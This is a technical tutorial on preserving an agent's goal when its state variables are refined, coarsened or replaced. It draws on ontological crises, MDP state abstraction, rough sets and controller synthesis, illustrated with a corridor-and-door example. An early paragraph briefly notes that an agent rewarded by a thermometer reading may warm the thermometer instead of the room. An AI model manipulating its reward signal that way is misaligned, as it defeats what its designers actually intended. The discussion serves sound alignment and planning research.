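# Keeping a goal region meaningful when an agent's state variables are refined, coarsened or replaced

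## Goal regions and the three ways a state space can change

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of its surroundings, which defines the states those surroundings can be in. The goal region is the set of states that count as success. A problem arises when the agent changes its model. It may start to measure position more finely, drop a detail to plan faster, or learn that the world does not contain the things its model described. The goal region is then still defined in terms of the old states, although the new model has different ones.

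*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the physical example of an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent's model contains atoms whose movement determines the temperature, so the agent can work out whether any state of the model meets the goal. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The region itself hasn't changed, but the agent's criterion for success depended on the movement of atoms and no longer applies to anything the agent represents. De Blanc calls the agent's model of its environment its ontology, and this predicament an ontological crisis.

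A goal defined on the agent's perceptions needs no translation when the model changes, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, takes this approach by maximizing the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. An agent rewarded according to a thermometer reading, for example, can warm the thermometer instead of the room. A goal about the room has to be defined on states of the room, and someone then has to translate it from one model to the next.

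### States, goals and policies

A state describes everything the model represents about the world at one moment, and the state space is the set of all states. Most models describe a state by the values of state variables, such as position or whether a door is shut. The goal region, written G, is a subset of the state space. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) express the same idea using a partition, a division of all the states into non-overlapping blocks. They say traditional AI planning can start from two blocks, the states that satisfy the goal and those that do not.

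The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives it six parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a reward function R;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one;
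- a distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A policy assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. An optimal policy is one that achieves the largest possible expected sum of discounted rewards from every state. That largest sum, for a start in state s, is the optimal value V\*(s), and it satisfies

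V\*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V\*(s′) ].

Abel notes that a reward function can encode any goal-driven task by being positive when the goal holds and zero or negative otherwise. Another way is to give the agent a negative reward for every step and end the run at the goal, which makes the shortest route the best one.

The example from here on uses step costs. Take a corridor of ten cells, x = 0 to 9, and a door that is open or shut. That makes 10 × 2 = 20 states. The agent can step left, step right or toggle the door, and the toggle works from any cell. A step into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. Every action costs 1, and the run ends once x is at least 7 and the door is shut, so that

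G = {(7, shut), (8, shut), (9, shut)},

which is 3 states out of 20. Later costs count in full, which means γ = 1. Abel's definition requires γ below 1, which keeps endless sums of rewards finite, but Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, allow the value 1, and it does no harm here because the agent can always reach the goal and end the run.

We can work out the optimal values by hand. Each action either changes x by one cell or flips the door, so the agent needs max(0, 7 − x) steps to the right, plus one toggle if the door is open. V\* is minus the total number of actions, which gives −8 from (0, open), −1 from (6, shut) and 0 inside G. More than one policy is optimal, since an agent at x = 3 with the door open can shut it now or on arrival and use the same number of actions.

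### Refinement, coarsening and replacement

We can compare two state spaces by how their states overlap. Dean and Givan call one partition a refinement of another if each block of the first lies inside a block of the second. The second partition is then the coarser one.

Refinement splits an agent's states into finer ones. Suppose the agent gets a better position sensor and divides every cell into a left and a right half, numbered h = 0 to 19. The state space grows from 20 states to 40, and every new state lies inside exactly one old state. Half-cells 14 and 15 make up the old cell 7, so the old goal becomes "h is at least 14 and the door is shut", a region of 6 states. Refinement and coarsening can also apply to a single variable in a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by conditional probabilities. *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives the example of an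 analyst splitting the state "Vehicle" into "Tank" and "Truck".

Coarsening merges states into blocks. Suppose the agent records only which pair of cells it is in, {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} or {8, 9}, with the pairs numbered b = 0 to 4. Including the door, 10 states remain, and they can no longer express G exactly. The block "b = 3, shut" contains both (6, shut), which is outside G, and (7, shut), which is inside it, so no condition on b and the door can separate them. Merging the 20 states into 10 reduces the number of possible goal regions from 2²⁰, a little over a million, to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

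Some coarsenings preserve the goal exactly. If the agent had merged cells 0 to 6 into one zone and cells 7 to 9 into another, the goal would be exactly one of the four remaining states. Abel gives an example where a whole variable can be dropped. An agent in a wide hallway wants to reach the exit at the far end, so its goal is a large enough y coordinate. The x coordinate does not affect success, so a grid of N × M cells can be reduced to M rows without losing the goal.

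Replacement swaps the old variables for new ones that neither split nor merge them. Suppose each old cell of the corridor is one metre long, and the new model divides the same ten metres into eight cells of 1.25 metres, numbered k = 0 to 7. New cell 0 covers all of old cell 0 and a quarter of old cell 1, so it doesn't fit inside any old cell. Old cell 1 overlaps new cells 0 and 1, so it doesn't fit inside any new cell. The edge of the goal, at seven metres, falls inside new cell 5, which runs from 6.25 to 7.5 metres.

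The number of states does not reliably show which change has happened. The eight-cell model has 16 states, fewer than 20, but it is not a coarsening. An agent that switches to half-cells and stops tracking the door at the same time still has 20 states, but it has replaced its state space because it split one variable and dropped another. Numbering the cells from right to left changes every label but leaves the states the same.

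A goal can lose its meaning in ways that such a comparison doesn't show. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that what people had treated as one universal problem is really many problems of differing difficulty. It sorts changes in level of detail into simpler reductions, cases of multiple realizability (different fine-grained arrangements can make up the same higher-level thing) and cases of incommensurability (the two descriptions have no common measure). A second large group covers problems caused by the environmental or social context. In the corridor, the agent might have been meant to shut the door to keep the heat in. If somebody removes the heater, the goal loses its purpose even though every state variable stays the same.

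### Which way the maps run

Two kinds of map connect an old state space with a new one. An abstraction map sends each fine state to the coarse state that contains it, while a translation map sends each new state to the old state it corresponds to. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Abel and de Blanc both write φ for theirs, so φ below stands for an abstraction map and τ for a translation map.

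The direction of τ can look backwards, since the agent is moving from the old model to the new one. But the goal is a test on old states. To apply it to a new state, the agent must first find the corresponding old state and then run the old test on that. De Blanc does this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every old state: apply the translation first and the utility function second, and the result is a utility function on new states. For a goal region the same step gives the pullback, the set of new states that τ sends into G:

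τ⁻¹(G) = { s′ : τ(s′) is in G }.

Under refinement, τ and the abstraction map are the same, because both send the new, fine states to the old, coarse ones. For the half-cells, τ(h, door) = (⌊h/2⌋, door), where the brackets mean rounding down. The pullback of the goal region is the set of 6 states found above. The map does not determine whether the person who set the goal would have been equally happy with all 6.

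Under coarsening, the abstraction map φ(x, door) = (⌊x/2⌋, door) takes old states to new ones, but translating a goal requires a map from new states to old ones. The new state "b = 3, shut" corresponds to two old states, so no single-valued map can recover the original old state from each new one, and the goal can fail to fit. *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* describes the same asymmetry, in which coarsening can undo a refinement, but a refinement can undo a coarsening only if no information was lost.

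If the agent chooses one cell in each pair to represent the pair, that choice determines the goal. The block containing cells 6 and 7 counts as success if cell 7 represents it but not if cell 6 does, and the old goal gives no reason to prefer either cell.

Weighting the fine states in a block by probability looks like a fairer compromise, but the right weights depend on how the agent reached the block, and so on its policy. Abel uses such weights to build a smaller MDP out of merged states. The weights in each block add up to 1, so they amount to a probabilistic map from coarse states back to fine ones. With equal weights, "b = 3, shut" would be a goal state with probability one half. But the partition does not supply the weights, and equal ones can be badly wrong here. If an agent starts at the left end with the door shut and accepts that block as success, it stops as soon as it enters the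 block, which is always at cell 6, so the right weight on cell 7 is zero.

Replacing the state space does not supply either map. In the eight-cell corridor one is easy to work out, because both models cover the same ten metres. New cell 5 covers 0.75 metres of old cell 6 and 0.5 metres of old cell 7. If the agent is equally likely to be anywhere within the cell, τ sends cell 5 to x = 6 with probability 0.6 and to x = 7 with probability 0.4. New cells 6 and 7 lie wholly beyond the seven-metre mark and cells 0 to 4 wholly before it, so only cell 5 straddles the mark. In the temperature case the models have no such shared scale, so the agent has to construct the map from whatever they do have in common. De Blanc proposes matching how the two models respond to the same actions and which observations they predict.

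### Merging without harm, and meaning after a change of model

Two bodies of work bear on this. The first, research on state abstraction, is about which states an agent may merge without harm. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five classes by what each one preserves. Harm can be defined precisely here because the original problem stays in place. Abel, for example, measures the loss from an abstraction as the gap in value between the optimal policy and the best policy that the merged states can represent, with both values taken in the original MDP.

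De Blanc asks what a goal means once the agent has given up the model that defined it. His agent believes its new model is more accurate, but its utility function covers only the states of the old one. It has no original problem to measure against, which puts it in a harder position than an agent that coarsens for speed. The agent with paired cells can keep the ten-cell description and consult it near the seventh cell, whereas the agent with the quantum model no longer believes the description it would need to consult. A long-lived agent could easily face both situations, merging states today to plan quickly and discarding the underlying model next year.

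Re-expressing a goal begins with comparing the old and new states to identify the kind of change. The next step is to see whether a map from new states to old ones exists. A refinement supplies one, a coarsening leaves a choice wherever a block mixes goal and non-goal states, and a replacement may require building one. This step is easy to skip without noticing. For example, a programmer who labels each pair of cells by its lower number and then runs the old test on the label has excluded cell 7 from the goal without deciding to. Once there is a map, the goal can be translated by pullback. Some new states may correspond to nothing the old goal classified, such as a door standing ajar when the old model included only open and shut, and those need a decision on other grounds. The last step is to check where an agent pursuing the translated goal ends up.

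## Testing whether a coarser state space can still express the goal

A goal region G can be expressed in the coarser space if and only if every block, the set of fine states merged into one coarse state, lies wholly inside G or wholly outside it. An agent that sees only the coarse state must judge every fine state in a block the same way, so it will misjudge some of them if the block contains both goal and non-goal states. In Dean and Givan's terms, the partition into blocks must refine the partition into goal and non-goal states.

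The same test has a form that is easier to compute. Let φ be the abstraction map. Then φ(G) is the set of coarse states that contain at least one goal state, and φ⁻¹(φ(G)) is the set of all fine states inside them. Mapping G to blocks and back in this way always returns every goal state, and G is expressible exactly when it returns nothing else:

φ⁻¹(φ(G)) = G.

If a block contains both a goal state g and a non-goal state n, φ(G) includes that block because it contains g. Mapping φ(G) back to the original states then returns n as well as g. If no block contains both kinds of state, mapping back returns only goal states.

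### Running the test

If the state space is finite, a program can test this in one pass over the fine states. For each state, it looks up the block and records there whether the state belongs to G. A block is mixed if it contains both states in G and states outside G. One mixed block is enough to show that the goal is not expressible, but finishing the pass is useful because the full list of mixed blocks shows where repairs are needed. In the corridor, the test takes 20 lookups, and with paired cells the only mixed block is "b = 3, shut".

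Many state spaces are too large to list. *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2018) considers a robot that searches for a missing person on a grid with unknown obstacles. An n × n grid gives more than 2 to the power n² states, so even a 10 × 10 grid gives more than 2¹⁰⁰. A constraint solver can test such a space without listing its states by searching for a witness, which is a pair of states in the same block with one in G and one outside it. If the solver proves that no witness exists, the goal is expressible. Random sampling may find a witness, but it cannot prove that there is none.

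If the coarsening drops a variable, the two states of a witness differ only in that variable, so the test is whether changing it alone can ever change success. If the definition of the goal never mentions the variable, changing it cannot change success. A definition can also mention a variable without depending on it, as "x is at least 7, and the door is open or shut" does with the door. With a continuous position, where both the blocks and the goal are intervals, it is enough to check where the goal's edges fall relative to the blocks. By this check, cell 5 is the only mixed cell in the eight-cell corridor.

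### The inner reading, the outer reading and the boundary

When the test fails, two unions of blocks can approximate G. The inner reading is the largest union contained in G, made up of the blocks whose states are all goal states. The outer reading is the smallest union that contains G, made up of the blocks with at least one goal state. It equals φ⁻¹(φ(G)), which the test has already computed. The boundary consists of the blocks in the outer reading but not the inner one, which are exactly the blocks that mix goal and non-goal states.

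Pawlak (1982), in *Rough sets*, studies the same pair of sets under the names "best lower approximation" and "best upper approximation". In one example, a hospital records its patients' symptoms, and an expert identifies the patients with a certain disease. Patients with the same symptoms form a group whose members are indistinguishable in the records. If the patients with the disease do not form a union of these groups, the disease cannot be defined by its symptoms. The records can then be used only to describe the patients who surely have the disease and those who possibly have it.

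Pawlak measures the quality of the approximation by its accuracy, which is the size of the inner reading divided by the size of the outer reading. A non-empty goal has accuracy 1 when it is expressible and 0 when no block lies wholly inside it. The readings for the corridor, where G has 3 states, are as follows, with sizes counted in fine states.

| Coarsening | Coarse states | Inner | Outer | Boundary | Accuracy |
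|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in pairs, door kept | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All ten cells, door dropped | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Zones 0–6 and 7–9, door kept | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With paired cells, the inner reading contains (8, shut) and (9, shut), and the outer reading adds (6, shut) and (7, shut). Without the door variable, each of cells 7, 8 and 9 becomes a block with one goal state and one non-goal state, so all six are boundary states. The smallest of the three models is the only one that can express the goal, so the number of coarse states is a poor guide to accuracy.

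Pawlak's 1982 definition of accuracy counts blocks, whereas the version now in common use counts states. The two agree for every row of the table but can differ when blocks are unequal in size. If the agent merges cells 6 and 7 and leaves 8 and 9 separate, counting blocks gives 2/3 and counting states gives 1/2. Accuracy also depends on the size of the goal. In Pawlak's example of measuring length in whole units, a length of 7.5 lies between 7 and 8, so its accuracy is 7/8. For a length of 70.5, it is 70/71, although the uncertainty is one unit in both cases. Accuracy doesn't measure how often the agent visits the boundary or how serious a wrong answer there would be.

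When a goal combines several conditions, the safe procedure is to work out the whole region G first and then apply the inner or outer reading once. According to the laws Pawlak lists, the inner reading of "A and B" is always the overlap of the two inner readings, but the outer reading of "A and B" can be smaller than the overlap of the two outer readings. For example, an agent can't be in cell 6 and cell 7 at once. If the coarser state space pairs those cells, though, each condition has the whole pair as its outer reading, so an agent that reads the conditions separately accepts the pair as success. With "or", the problem is in the inner reading. "In cell 6 or in cell 7" is exactly one pair, yet each condition alone has an empty inner reading.

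### Planners use the outer reading

A planner often estimates the remaining cost by solving a coarser problem, which requires the outer reading. Suppose the coarse model has a move from one block to another whenever some fine state in the first has a move into the second, at the same cost of 1. Replacing each state in a real plan that reaches G with its block then gives a coarse plan. Steps inside a block drop out, and every other step is a coarse move. The final block contains a goal state, so it counts as a goal under the outer reading. The coarse plan costs no more than the real one, so the lowest-cost coarse plan never overestimates the real cost. The search method A\*, which explores states in order of cost so far plus estimated remaining cost, relies on this property to guarantee a lowest-cost plan.

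With paired cells, the estimate from (0, open) is one toggle plus three moves, or 4. The true cost is 8, so the estimate is loose but valid. The inner reading would break the guarantee that the estimate never exceeds the true cost. At (7, shut) the true cost is 0, but under the inner reading that state's block is not part of the goal and the nearest goal block is one move away, so the estimate is 1.

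The outer reading is harmless in a search that still checks the real goal on fine states. Without that check, an agent that acts on the outer reading can falsely report success. The agent with paired cells does this when it stops at cell 6. An agent that has dropped the door variable and starts from (0, open) walks to cell 7 and stops with the door still open. It has no reason to use the toggle because the toggle changes nothing in its model.

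Saribatur and Eiter accept the same kind of error in answer set programming, where a programmer writes a problem as logical rules and the solutions are certain models of those rules, called answer sets. Their method shrinks a program by merging values or by omitting statements, which is like dropping a variable. Every original solution maps to a solution of the smaller program, but the smaller program may also have spurious solutions that match no original solution.

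To keep every solution, the method has to change some rules. If the values 2 and 3 merge into k, then "k ≤ k" holds even though 3 ≤ 2 is false, so the method makes the conclusion of a rule that depends on the comparison optional. It must delete any rule that forbids something and mentions an omitted statement. In the robot example, one rule forbids the robot and an obstacle from sharing a cell. With obstacles omitted, a shortened version would forbid the robot from being in any cell. Saribatur and Eiter use the smaller program to look for cases where the robot's policy fails. This search cannot miss a failure, but somebody has to check each failure it finds against the original program.

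### Controllers need the inner reading

Controller synthesis produces a controller together with a proof that it meets its specification, so a false success would defeat the purpose. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, show how to carry a specification from a plant, meaning the system under control, to a finite abstraction and then carry the controller back. Write F₁(x₁, u) for the set of states the plant may enter from x₁ under input u, and F₂(x₂, u) for the same in the abstraction. A relation Q links every plant state to at least one abstract state. An input is admissible in a state if it leads to at least one next state. Q is a feedback refinement relation if two conditions hold for every linked pair (x₁, x₂):

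1. every input that is admissible at x₂ is also admissible at x₁;
2. for each such input u, Q(F₁(x₁, u)) ⊆ F₂(x₂, u).

The second condition requires the abstraction to list, as possible outcomes, all abstract states that could describe the plant after the input. A plant state may be linked to several abstract states, for example when a sensor cannot detect which side of a cell edge the plant is on.

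A specification here is a set of acceptable runs, such as all runs that reach G. An abstract run can belong to an abstract specification only if every sequence of plant states that matches it step by step meets the original specification. For a goal region, this requires the inner reading. Suppose an abstract run enters mixed blocks but never a block wholly inside G. Picking a non-goal state from each block gives a matching sequence that never reaches G, so the abstract specification must exclude the run. The definition is strict because it covers even sequences that the plant could not follow. For example, an agent that steps left from cell 8 must be in cell 7, but the pair {6, 7} still does not count.

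Reissig and colleagues prove that if a controller solves the abstract problem, the same controller solves the real one when it receives the plant's state through Q. It needs only the block as input and does not have to store the abstraction, which could have millions of states and billions of transitions. Conversely, they prove that if every controller that fits the abstraction also fits the plant through Q, and produces no behaviour there that the abstraction lacks, then Q must be a feedback refinement relation.

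Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Classification of simulation relations for symbolic control*, set out the correctness argument as a chain of inclusions. With R for the relation, Σ₁ for the real specification and Σ₂ for the abstract one, it runs

real behaviour ⊆ R⁻¹(abstract behaviour) ⊆ R⁻¹(Σ₂) ⊆ Σ₁.

The first inclusion follows from how the real controller is related to the abstract one, and the second holds because the abstract controller solves its problem. The last inclusion is a requirement on the specification. The outer reading violates it whenever a block contains both goal and non-goal states, because R⁻¹ then brings in the non-goal states.

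Under the inner reading, synthesis can classify a reachable goal as unreachable. Without the door variable, no block lies wholly inside G, so no controller can satisfy the abstract specification, although the agent can reach G from every state. The abstraction's transitions can cause the same failure. When cells are paired, a step right from cell 0 stays in the pair {0, 1} and a step right from cell 1 leaves it, so the abstraction must list both outcomes. A planner may pick the favourable outcome, but a controller must allow for the unfavourable one at every step, and the coarse model does not rule out staying in the first pair forever. Calbert and colleagues likewise give an example of a controllable system for which no feedback refinement relation leads to a valid controller. In the corridor, treating two steps right as a single input removes the problem, because that input moves the agent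 from either cell of a pair into the next pair. Four such inputs take an agent with a shut door from the first pair to the last, which the inner reading counts as part of the goal.

*Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (Liu, 2018) builds the inner reading into its definition of an abstraction. An abstract state may carry the label "Goal" only if every concrete state it stands for carries it. This rule protects only conditions that don't negate a label. A block with one hazardous state and one safe state would lose the label "Hazard", so a controller told to avoid that label would be free to enter the block. The designer has to label the safe states "Safe" instead. This agrees with another of Pawlak's laws, that the inner reading of the safe states is everything outside the outer reading of the hazardous ones.

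A coarser state space can express the goal without preserving the behaviour that reaches it. In an example from Liu, states x₀ and x₁ form one block and the goal state x₂ forms the other, so the goal passes the test. Action b leads to the goal from x₀ and action a leads to it from x₁. In each case, the other action leaves the state unchanged. No fixed action works for both x₀ and x₁, so the block alone does not determine which action to take. A controller with memory could still reach the goal by trying a and then, if it is still in the same block, b.

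If synthesis fails on a coarse abstraction, it may succeed on a finer one. Liu notes that earlier methods for general nonlinear systems were sound but not complete, meaning that any controller they found was correct, but they could fail to find one that existed. For discrete-time systems, he proves that if some controller meets the specification robustly, that is, despite small disturbances, then an algorithm can build an abstraction fine enough to find a controller, though possibly a less robust one. He does not establish how many states this takes and leaves complexity to later work.

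### Shrinking the target when the match is approximate

Some abstractions replace the system with a simpler continuous model whose state only stays close to the real one. *Continuous and discrete abstractions for planning, applied to ship docking* (Meyer, Yin and colleagues) does this for a ship with a six-dimensional model. The simpler model removes the ship's velocities from the state and treats them as commands. A low-level controller keeps the ship within ε of the simpler model in each variable.

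The bound has to hold at all times, including when the command changes. Meyer and colleagues keep each command constant for one sampling period and find a set that the ship's error cannot leave during that period. They also require that the jump to the next command returns the error to the set of errors allowed at the start of a period. The same argument then applies to every later period, so the bound holds indefinitely.

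The ship has to reach a target set and stay there while avoiding unsafe sets. Meyer and colleagues plan for the simpler model with a smaller target and larger unsafe sets:

- the shrunken target is { x : x + [−ε, ε] ⊆ target };
- the expanded unsafe set is { x + e : x is unsafe and e is in [−ε, ε] }.

If the simpler model's state is in the shrunken target, every possible position of the ship is in the original target. The same margin keeps the ship out of the unsafe sets. In the corridor, the target runs from 7 to 10 metres. An error of up to 0.4 metres shrinks it to 7.4 to 9.6 metres, and an error above 1.5 metres leaves no target.

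This loss adds to the loss from dividing the space into cells. Meyer and colleagues then build a discrete abstraction of the simpler model, so only cells inside the shrunken target may count. With the eight cells of 1.25 metres, the original target fully contains cells 6 and 7. If the target shrinks by 0.4 metres at each end, only cell 6 still fits. Shrinking it by 0.6 metres at each end leaves 1.8 metres, more than the length of a cell, but no cell lies wholly inside it, so the inner reading is empty.

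### What to do after a failed test

The smallest repair is to split the blocks that the test listed. With paired cells, splitting "b = 3, shut" into its two cells gives 11 coarse states, which can express the goal. The goal shows where to split, but a good plan may require further splits.

Restoring the door variable everywhere is simpler to describe than splitting only cells 7, 8 and 9 by the door, but it returns the agent to all 20 states, while the split gives 13. The larger model may still be preferable because it uses the same variables in every state and lets other goals refer to the door.

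The remaining option is to accept either the inner or the outer reading and state its error. The inner reading suits an agent that acts on the answer, as long as it contains a state the agent can still reach. With paired cells, it wrongly excludes (7, shut), so an agent coming from the left has to walk one cell further than necessary. The outer reading wrongly includes (6, shut), so it suits an agent that will check the fine state before relying on the answer. The statement of the error should name the boundary states as well as the accuracy. The agent should also keep the original G so that a later change of variables does not build on the error.

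An agent can also use both readings and refine only when they give different results. The real goal is unreachable if even the outer reading is unreachable in the planner's coarse model, and it is achievable if synthesis finds a controller for the inner reading. If the outer reading is reachable but synthesis finds no controller for the inner one, the agent can't tell from the coarse model whether the real goal is achievable, and has to look at the mixed blocks or at the moves that the model leaves uncertain.

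## Choosing an abstraction that also preserves optimal behaviour

A coarse state space can express the goal and still merge states that need different actions, as Liu's three-state example showed. Abel asks that an abstraction allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and shorten planning or learning. He does not list being able to tell from a coarse state whether the goal holds. An agent that must both perform well and recognise success needs an abstraction with two separate properties, neither of which guarantees the other.

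### Five conditions for merging states

The conditions use action values. Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, so V\*(s) is the largest value of Q\*(s, a) over all actions a. Qπ(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent instead follows the policy π after taking a.

In the five classes of Li and colleagues, from the finest to the coarsest, merged states share:

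1. their one-step model, meaning that each action gives the same expected reward and the same chance of moving to each block;
2. their action values under every policy;
3. their optimal action values, Q\*(s, a) for every a;
4. an optimal action and its value;
5. an optimal action, whatever its value.

Each condition implies the next, provided that "every policy" means every policy that gives merged states the same action. Hao, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States*, write the strictest condition, which they call model-irrelevance, as a pair of equations. For any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same block, every action a and every block B,

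R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a),

where both sums run over the states s′ in B. Each sum is the chance of landing somewhere in B, so merged states may lead to different fine states as long as they lead to the same blocks equally often.

A grouping that satisfies both equations is a bisimulation. It has this name because two bisimilar MDPs can simulate each other, so anything an agent can do in one it can also do in the other. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1960 on lumpability, the question of when a random process's next state still depends only on its current state after states are merged.

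### Counting blocks in the corridor

We can work out by hand how far each condition lets the corridor shrink. If the agent cannot leave the three goal states and actions there have zero cost, those states merge under every condition.

No other two states share a one-step model. Cells 8 and 9 with the door open come closest, since toggling the door reaches the goal from either. But a step left leads from 9 to 8 and from 8 to 7, and cell 7 differs from both because a step left from it leads to cell 6, where shutting the door is not enough to reach the goal. This gives 18 blocks, one for the goal and 17 containing a single state each.

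Requiring equal action values under every policy also gives 18 blocks, because some policies separate cells 8 and 9. One such policy steps left in both cells and toggles in cell 7. An agent that steps left and then follows this policy uses 2 actions in total from cell 8 and 3 from cell 9. If the agent instead acts optimally after the first action, toggling is worth −1 and a step in either direction is worth −2 from either cell. Requiring only equal optimal action values therefore merges the two states and leaves 17 blocks.

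If merged states need to share only an optimal action and its value, (5, shut) and (6, open) can merge, because both are two actions from the goal and stepping right is optimal in both. A similar pair exists at every distance from 2 to 7, which gives six blocks. At distance 1, the agent must step right from (6, shut) but toggle in cells 7 to 9, so there are two blocks. The state (0, open), at distance 8, and the goal each form one more block, for a total of 10.

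An abstraction that preserves only the optimal action needs two blocks, "x is at most 6" and "x is at least 7", so it drops the door variable. Stepping right is optimal in cells 0 to 6, and toggling is optimal in cells 7 to 9 when the door is open. Every action is optimal in G, so the goal states can be grouped with the toggle states.

### What planning and learning guarantee

An agent plans with an abstraction by solving the smaller MDP built from weighted averages over each block, then giving every fine state the action chosen for its block. Walsh and colleagues restate the 2006 theorem that the resulting policy is optimal in the original MDP under the four stricter conditions, but can be suboptimal when merged states share only an optimal action.

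A separate theorem covers Q-learning, a method that estimates action values from experience. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent moves its estimate for the old block towards a target:

Q(φ(s), a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(φ(s′), a′).

Under the three strictest conditions for merging states, Q-learning's estimates converge and yield an optimal policy. If merged states share only an optimal action and its value, the estimates may not converge unless the agent chooses actions using a fixed policy, but the action with the highest estimate is optimal either way. If merged states share an optimal action but not its value, Q-learning can learn a suboptimal policy.

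| Merged states share | Fewest blocks | Planning guarantee | Q-learning guarantee | Expresses G in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model | 18 | optimal | converges, optimal | yes |
| Action values of every policy | 18 | optimal | converges, optimal | yes |
| Optimal action values | 17 | optimal | converges, optimal | yes |
| An optimal action and its value | 10 | optimal | optimal, may not converge | yes |
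| An optimal action and membership of G | 3 | none | none | yes |
| An optimal action | 2 | none | none | no |
| Membership of G | 2 | none | none | yes |

The block containing (5, shut) and (6, open) illustrates the lack of convergence. Stepping right is worth −2 from both states. Toggling is worth −4 from (5, shut), because the agent has to shut the door again later, and −2 from (6, open). The estimate for toggling therefore drifts with the mix of states the agent visits. It should not rise above −2, so stepping right is still optimal.

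In the two-block corridor, averaging removes the information the planner needs. Once x is at least 7, toggling and stepping right both give a reward of −1 if the door is open and 0 in G, and both leave the agent in the same block. Their average rewards are equal whatever the weights, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. Toggling is better when the door is open because it takes the agent from a state with value −1 to one with value 0, but the abstraction has merged those two states. If the planner chooses stepping right, an agent that arrives with the door open walks to cell 9 and pushes against the end wall forever.

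The two blocks can still represent the best policy, which is to step right in one and toggle in the other. Three actions and two blocks allow only nine fixed policies, so an agent could find the best one by trying each in the real corridor. Walsh and colleagues also note that methods which search over policies directly may succeed where Q-learning fails. Keeping G as a third block fixes planning in this example, since the smaller MDP with equal weights then gives the right action in every block, but the general theorem does not guarantee this result.

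Only the strictest of the five conditions ensures that the sequence of blocks is itself an MDP. When (8, open) and (9, open) share a block, a step left leaves the block from cell 8 but not from cell 9, so knowing the agent's earlier moves helps predict what comes next. A planner working only towards the original goal can still act optimally, because both cells are one action from success. But predictions become less accurate, and the agent might plan less well for a different goal, such as reaching cell 7 and stopping there with the door open.

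If merged states do not share an optimal action, no amount of learning lets the agent act optimally in both. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs an MDP with four states and two actions, then merges two states that need different actions. The merged states have identical rewards, and their transition probabilities can be almost the same. Each time the agent enters the merged pair, it is equally likely to be in either state, and it observes nothing that distinguishes them. It therefore chooses correctly half the time and reaches the rewarding state half as often as it could. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with optimal play, grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

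### Behaviour without the goal, and the goal without behaviour

The abstraction with two blocks, "x is at most 6" and "x is at least 7", keeps an optimal action for every state but hides whether the goal holds, because the right-hand block contains three goal states and three states with the door open. An agent that steps right and then toggles the door reaches G by the shortest route, but something outside its model must end the run. Otherwise it toggles again, reopens the door and keeps alternating between goal and non-goal states.

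Two other blocks, "goal" and "not goal", express G exactly but support no good policy, because the agent must take the same action in all 17 non-goal states. Always stepping right succeeds only if the door starts shut, always toggling succeeds only from cells 7 to 9, and always stepping left never succeeds. An agent that chooses between stepping right and toggling at random, with equal probability, eventually reaches the goal, but from (0, open) it needs about 15 actions on average, when 8 would be enough. Using the best probabilities reduces the average only to about 11.

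In the corridor, the four stricter conditions all keep the goal intact because they preserve V\*. With a reward of −1 per action and no other rewards, V\* is 0 in every goal state and at most −1 everywhere else, so states with equal values are either all in the goal or all outside it. The same holds for any task in which no state outside G has the same optimal value as a state inside it.

This can fail when there is a second source of reward. Suppose the action that enters G earns a bonus of 10 on top of its usual reward of −1, entering a charging dock at (0, open) earns the same bonus, and either event ends the run. The dock and the three goal states then have the same rewards and no future, so even the strictest condition allows them to merge. From (2, shut), the agent can dock in 3 actions for a total of 7 or reach G in 5 actions for a total of 5, so it docks. An observer who sees only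 the merged block can tell that the run ended with a bonus, but not whether the agent is in the right place with the door shut.

The remedy is to require that merged states also agree on whether they belong to G. When the condition concerns optimal actions or optimal action values, it is enough to split each mixed block into its goal and non-goal states, because the states in each piece still share whatever they shared before. Bisimulation may require further splits, because splitting one block can make another violate the condition. In Abel's hallway, each row of the grid is a block. If the goal is only the left half of the top row, but the reward covers the whole row, the top row has to be split in two. States in the row below then step up into different halves depending on their x coordinate, so they no longer share a one-step model. Starting with a partition into goal and non-goal states,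 as Dean and Givan do, avoids the problem as long as the agent then keeps splitting until every block meets the condition.

### Merging states that are only nearly alike

Exact agreement is rare outside small examples, and checking for it can require solving the task first, which defeats the purpose of abstraction. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow states to merge when they are close. In the version based on optimal action values, two states may share a block if Q\*(s₁, a) and Q\*(s₂, a) differ by at most ε for every action a. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and π is the policy obtained by planning on the blocks, then from every state s

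V\*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where Vπ(s) is the value of following π in the original MDP.

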